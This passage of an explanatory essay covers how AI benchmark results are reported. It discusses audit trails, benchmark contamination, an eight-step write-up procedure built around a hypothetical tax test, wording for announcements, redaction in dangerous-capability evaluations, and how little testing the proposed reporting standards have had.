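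The system also traces each score to the exact test behind it. For example, a claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on "MATH" refers to its accuracy on the advanced part of the MATH-500 benchmark, which the firm Artificial Analysis reported. A reader who knows this is less likely to take the score as a measure of mathematical ability in general.

Reuel and colleagues applied the system to about 50,000 combinations of model and measurement and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. For 180 pairings of model and benchmark that both the developer and an outsider had reported, the developers' entries contained none of these settings, while the outsiders' contained 16.6% on average. Some of the missing settings may appear in papers that the system doesn't collect. The lack of independent checks is harder to explain this way, because only one party had reported 98.2%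 of all pairings. When several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the system's 5% threshold about half the time.

*Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for programming benchmarks: "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Anyone who publishes a score would also publish how people checked the tasks, which tasks they removed, what the tests require that the instructions don't mention, and how they limited leaks. If some tasks are cleaner than the rest, the publisher would give a second score for those alone.

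Ganhotra imagines an engineering director who sees "70% on SWE-bench Verified" in a sales presentation and reorganises a team around the model. The director doesn't know that the model may have seen some of the answers in training, or that OpenAI has abandoned the benchmark. Companies sometimes mention such problems. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5, it put an asterisk beside the model's SWE-Bench Pro score to note evidence of memorisation. But the asterisk doesn't show whether memorisation added one point or 20. The director could work that out from a second score on tasks the model hadn't seen in training.

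OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro shows that such checking is possible. An automatic filter flagged 286 suspicious tasks, which AI agents and experienced programmers then examined. But Ganhotra points out that the company didn't publish its verdicts on individual tasks, so outsiders can't recalculate a model's score without the broken ones. Outsiders can check even less when a company reports a score on its own benchmark. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.5 scored 73.1% on "Expert-SWE (Internal)" without disclosing what the test contains.

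### Eight steps for a tax test

The procedure below combines these proposals with the checklist that Bean and colleagues drew up after reviewing 445 benchmarks. Suppose a company gives its model 200 multiple-choice questions about personal income tax, and the model gets 168 right (84%). Twelve accountants answer the same questions without their usual software and average 71%. The company could write up the result in eight steps.

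| Step | What the company could write |
|---|---|
| 1. Name the target capability | Preparing a correct tax return for a member of the public |
| 2. State the assumed link | We assume that a model with better knowledge of the rules will make fewer mistakes on returns. We have not checked this. |
| 3. List what the test left out | Asking for missing facts, reading receipts, completing forms |
| 4. Describe the baseline and elicitation | Twelve accountants from one firm, with five hours and no tax software. The model had one attempt at each question and no web search. |
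| 5. Give the uncertainty | Model 84% (95% interval 79% to 89%); accountants 71% (65% to 77%) |
| 6. State what the result does and doesn't support | The model answers such questions better than these accountants did without software. We don't know whether it prepares better returns. |
| 7. Say what would change the conclusion | We think the model is worth trying on real returns if an accountant checks each one. We would drop this plan if it scored under 70% on new questions. |
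| 8. Put the main limit in the title or first sentence | The model has not yet prepared a tax return. |

The first step is easier if the target is something people can count. Salaudeen and colleagues advise readers to ask what a company is claiming, what it tested and whether the two match. They distinguish abilities that people can measure directly, such as accurate arithmetic, from abstractions such as intelligence. "Tax expertise" is an abstraction, and two people might never agree on whether the model has it. The company can count the share of returns without an error, so it can later check how well its test predicted that share.

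The best support for the assumed link would be results from the target. The company could test ten models on both the questions and a set of real returns, and see whether the models with higher scores on the questions make fewer mistakes on the returns. If it expects people to use the model as an assistant, it should test people alone, the model alone and people with the model, as *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* recommends for studies of uplift. A company that uses a low score to rule out a danger must argue that the tested skill is necessary for the dangerous task.

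For targets that are too dangerous to test, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* proposes to judge a proxy by its similarity to the target. Experts would rate both tasks on 18 features, such as complexity, knowledge of chemistry, the tools required and how easily others could detect the activity. A formula would combine the ratings into a similarity score, S. Researchers would then collect many pairs of tasks on which they could measure uplift safely, and estimate how the chance that a proxy is valid depends on similarity:

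P(valid) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β₀ − β₁S))

A proxy counts as valid here if uplift on it and uplift on the target correlate at 0.25 or higher. In the paper's example, the proxy is to design a way of making a harmless protein, and the target is to plan how to acquire materials that could also serve as a weapon. The similarity between the two tasks is 0.78. β₀ and β₁ would come from the data, but the example sets them at 0.75 and 1.59, which gives the proxy an 88% chance of being valid under the formula.

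That 88% is only an illustration, because the paper's values for β₀ and β₁ aren't based on data. With the same values, a proxy that had nothing in common with its target (S = 0) would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The standard for validity, a correlation of 0.25, is also very low, since it explains only about 6% of the variation in uplift. The similarity formula needs work too, because as printed, doubling the weight on every feature halves the similarity, even though the features' relative importance hasn't changed.

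The paper presents all this as an example for others to refine, but a writer can already use its basic idea of comparing the proxy and the target feature by feature. Answering the tax questions and preparing a real return require much the same knowledge, but a return takes longer, requires the preparer to gather information and has consequences for the client. Those differences belong in the third step, the list of what the test left out.

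Bean and colleagues also want evaluators to check whether a test measures things it shouldn't. They suggest letting models answer GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, with a mathematical expression that a computer then works out, so that a slip in multiplication wouldn't count as a failure of reasoning. The tax test could do the same with percentages. Their checklist also includes an analysis of errors. If 20 of the model's 32 wrong answers were on the 25 questions about foreign income, the model got 20% of those questions right and 93% of the rest. For someone with a bank account abroad, the 20% matters much more than the overall 84%.

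Bean and colleagues don't expect every benchmark to satisfy every item. They recommend publishing the completed checklist as an appendix, with a reason for each skipped item. "We couldn't afford more than 12 accountants" is a good reason, and stating it is more informative than leaving the omission unexplained.

For the fifth step, the standard error of the model's score is √(0.84 × 0.16 / 200), or about 2.6 percentage points, and multiplying that by 1.96 gives the interval of about five points either side. If the accountants' individual scores had a standard deviation of ten points, the interval for their average would be 65% to 77%. The company can therefore be fairly confident that the model did better than similar accountants would do on similar questions. The intervals account only for chance in the choice of questions and accountants, not for the difference between answering questions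 and preparing returns.

Uncertainty matters even more when companies compare models. *Coding Agents Have Converged* (2026) examined 29 pairs of top entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard and could not distinguish the score difference in any pair from chance.

The new questions in the seventh step check for leaks, so the company should write them after training ends and keep them private. It should also choose the 70% threshold before it sees the new score.

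### Three ways to announce the result

The company's marketing team might suggest this headline:

> AI beats accountants at tax

It comes from the same data as the table, but it leaves out the multiple-choice format and the missing software. It also refers to the questions only as "tax", which most readers will take to mean the work they pay an accountant to do.

A nervous lawyer might prefer this:

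> Early findings suggest AI may have potential to support some aspects of tax work, although performance can vary and further research is needed

This would be just as true of a model that scored 30% or 99%, so a reader can't use it to decide anything. It also gives a journalist nothing specific to report, which makes the marketing team's version more tempting.

A precise announcement could read:

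> **AI model answers 84% of multiple-choice tax questions but has not yet prepared a tax return**
>
> The model correctly answered 168 of 200 questions about personal income tax (95% interval 79% to 89%). Twelve accountants working without their usual software averaged 71%. Every question supplied the facts needed to answer it, so the test doesn't show whether the model would notice that a client had left something out.

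This takes less than a minute to read, and it puts "multiple-choice" in the main claim, which news stories repeat more reliably than caveats. Of the result's many limits, the headline should include the one most likely to change what readers do. Someone deciding whether to let the model file their return needs to know that it has never prepared one. The company can mention in the second sentence that there were only 12 accountants.

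### What careful reporting costs

To keep the extra work small, McCaslin and colleagues provide a three-page template, which may even save evaluators time, and they found that a few sentences are enough for many of the criteria. But companies would have to repeat much of this work for every test, and a report on a dozen benchmarks could become too long for most people to read. The usual solution is to put the main limitation in the title, a short summary below it and the details in an appendix.

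*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) proposes a summary modelled on food nutrition labels. The benchmark is about how chatbots affect people's wellbeing. Each label would link to the measurements and conversations behind it. Labels like these could reach parents and teachers who don't read technical papers. They could also become another score that people read too much into, especially if few follow the links.

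A company that announces "84% of multiple-choice questions" may also lose customers to a rival that announces "beats accountants". Salaudeen and colleagues suggest that governments should require developers to explain which claims their tests support, and why, before anyone uses an AI system in a critical area such as healthcare. A rule for everyone would remove much of the disadvantage of careful reporting. Business customers could have a similar effect by refusing to consider scores without an audit trail.

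Tests of dangerous abilities raise a different problem, because a sample question about a pathogen could help an attacker. STREAM lets companies redact the hazardous parts as long as readers can still see how difficult the task is. Its example leaves out the pathogen's name and the genetic changes but shows that the model had to write a detailed laboratory protocol. A company may also leave out sensitive details if it gives them to an independent organisation, such as a government AI safety institute, and publishes that organisation's statement about them. Readers then have to trust the organisation because they can't check the details themselves.

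Even a heavily redacted example can be useful. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private set of 33 questions about biological weapons, and Reed and colleagues couldn't tell whether these tested simple recall or the ability to plan. One redacted question would probably have shown which, and publishing it would do little to help future models memorise the test.

Caveats can mislead when the danger is real. Suppose a model outscores virologists on a written test, and the company adds that this doesn't prove the model could help an amateur make a weapon. That is true, but it may reassure readers even though the test doesn't prove the model couldn't help. The company should therefore also explain why the score may understate the danger, such as weak prompts or safety filters that were active during the test. STREAM helps by asking for the most relevant statistics, which will usually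 include the model's best score as well as its average. In one of its examples, a model averages 47.3% but reaches 68.8% in its best run, which could matter more if an attacker can keep trying. STREAM also asks companies to predict how much the model's performance could improve in the months after release.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* argues that overlooking a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. It recommends that uplift trials be large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest effect that would matter for safety. If a trial finds no significant difference, researchers should test whether any effect falls within limits they set beforehand, and claim safety only if it does. The Active Site laboratory trial had a wide confidence interval and would probably have failed this test if the limit had been a doubling of beginners' success rate.

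### How much testing the proposals have had

Most of the proposals come from people with long experience of bad reporting, but that experience isn't evidence that readers will understand the new version better.

| Proposal | What it rests on | Tests on readers |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | Earlier model reports and advice from 23 experts | Five people used a draft to grade two reports |
| *Evaluation Cards* | A review of 52 papers, and 12 interviews | Interviewees commented on the system; a usability study is planned |
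| Bean and colleagues' checklist | A review of 445 benchmarks | None reported |
| Salaudeen and colleagues' three questions | Theory from psychological testing, with a worked example | None reported |
| *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* on task similarity | A method with invented numbers | None reported |
| Ganhotra's audit trail | The history of programming benchmarks | None reported |

Five people graded reports with STREAM to check whether its wording was clear and consistent. They weren't testing whether a better report leads to better conclusions. The interviewees who saw Evaluation Cards generally liked it, and one called the time it saved "huge". That is encouraging, but people can like a summary and still misread it. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues had experts check their measurements and the AI model that scores conversations, but those checks don't show what a parent would conclude from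 a label.

The eight-step procedure is untested too. Its last step has the most experimental support, which comes from health news. In a simple experiment, researchers could show each participant one of the three tax announcements, then ask whether they would let the model file their return and whether they would use it to check a return they had prepared themselves. The precise version should make people more cautious about letting the model file without putting them off using it to check. If it made them equally wary of both, it would have lowered their trust without helping them decide when to use the model.
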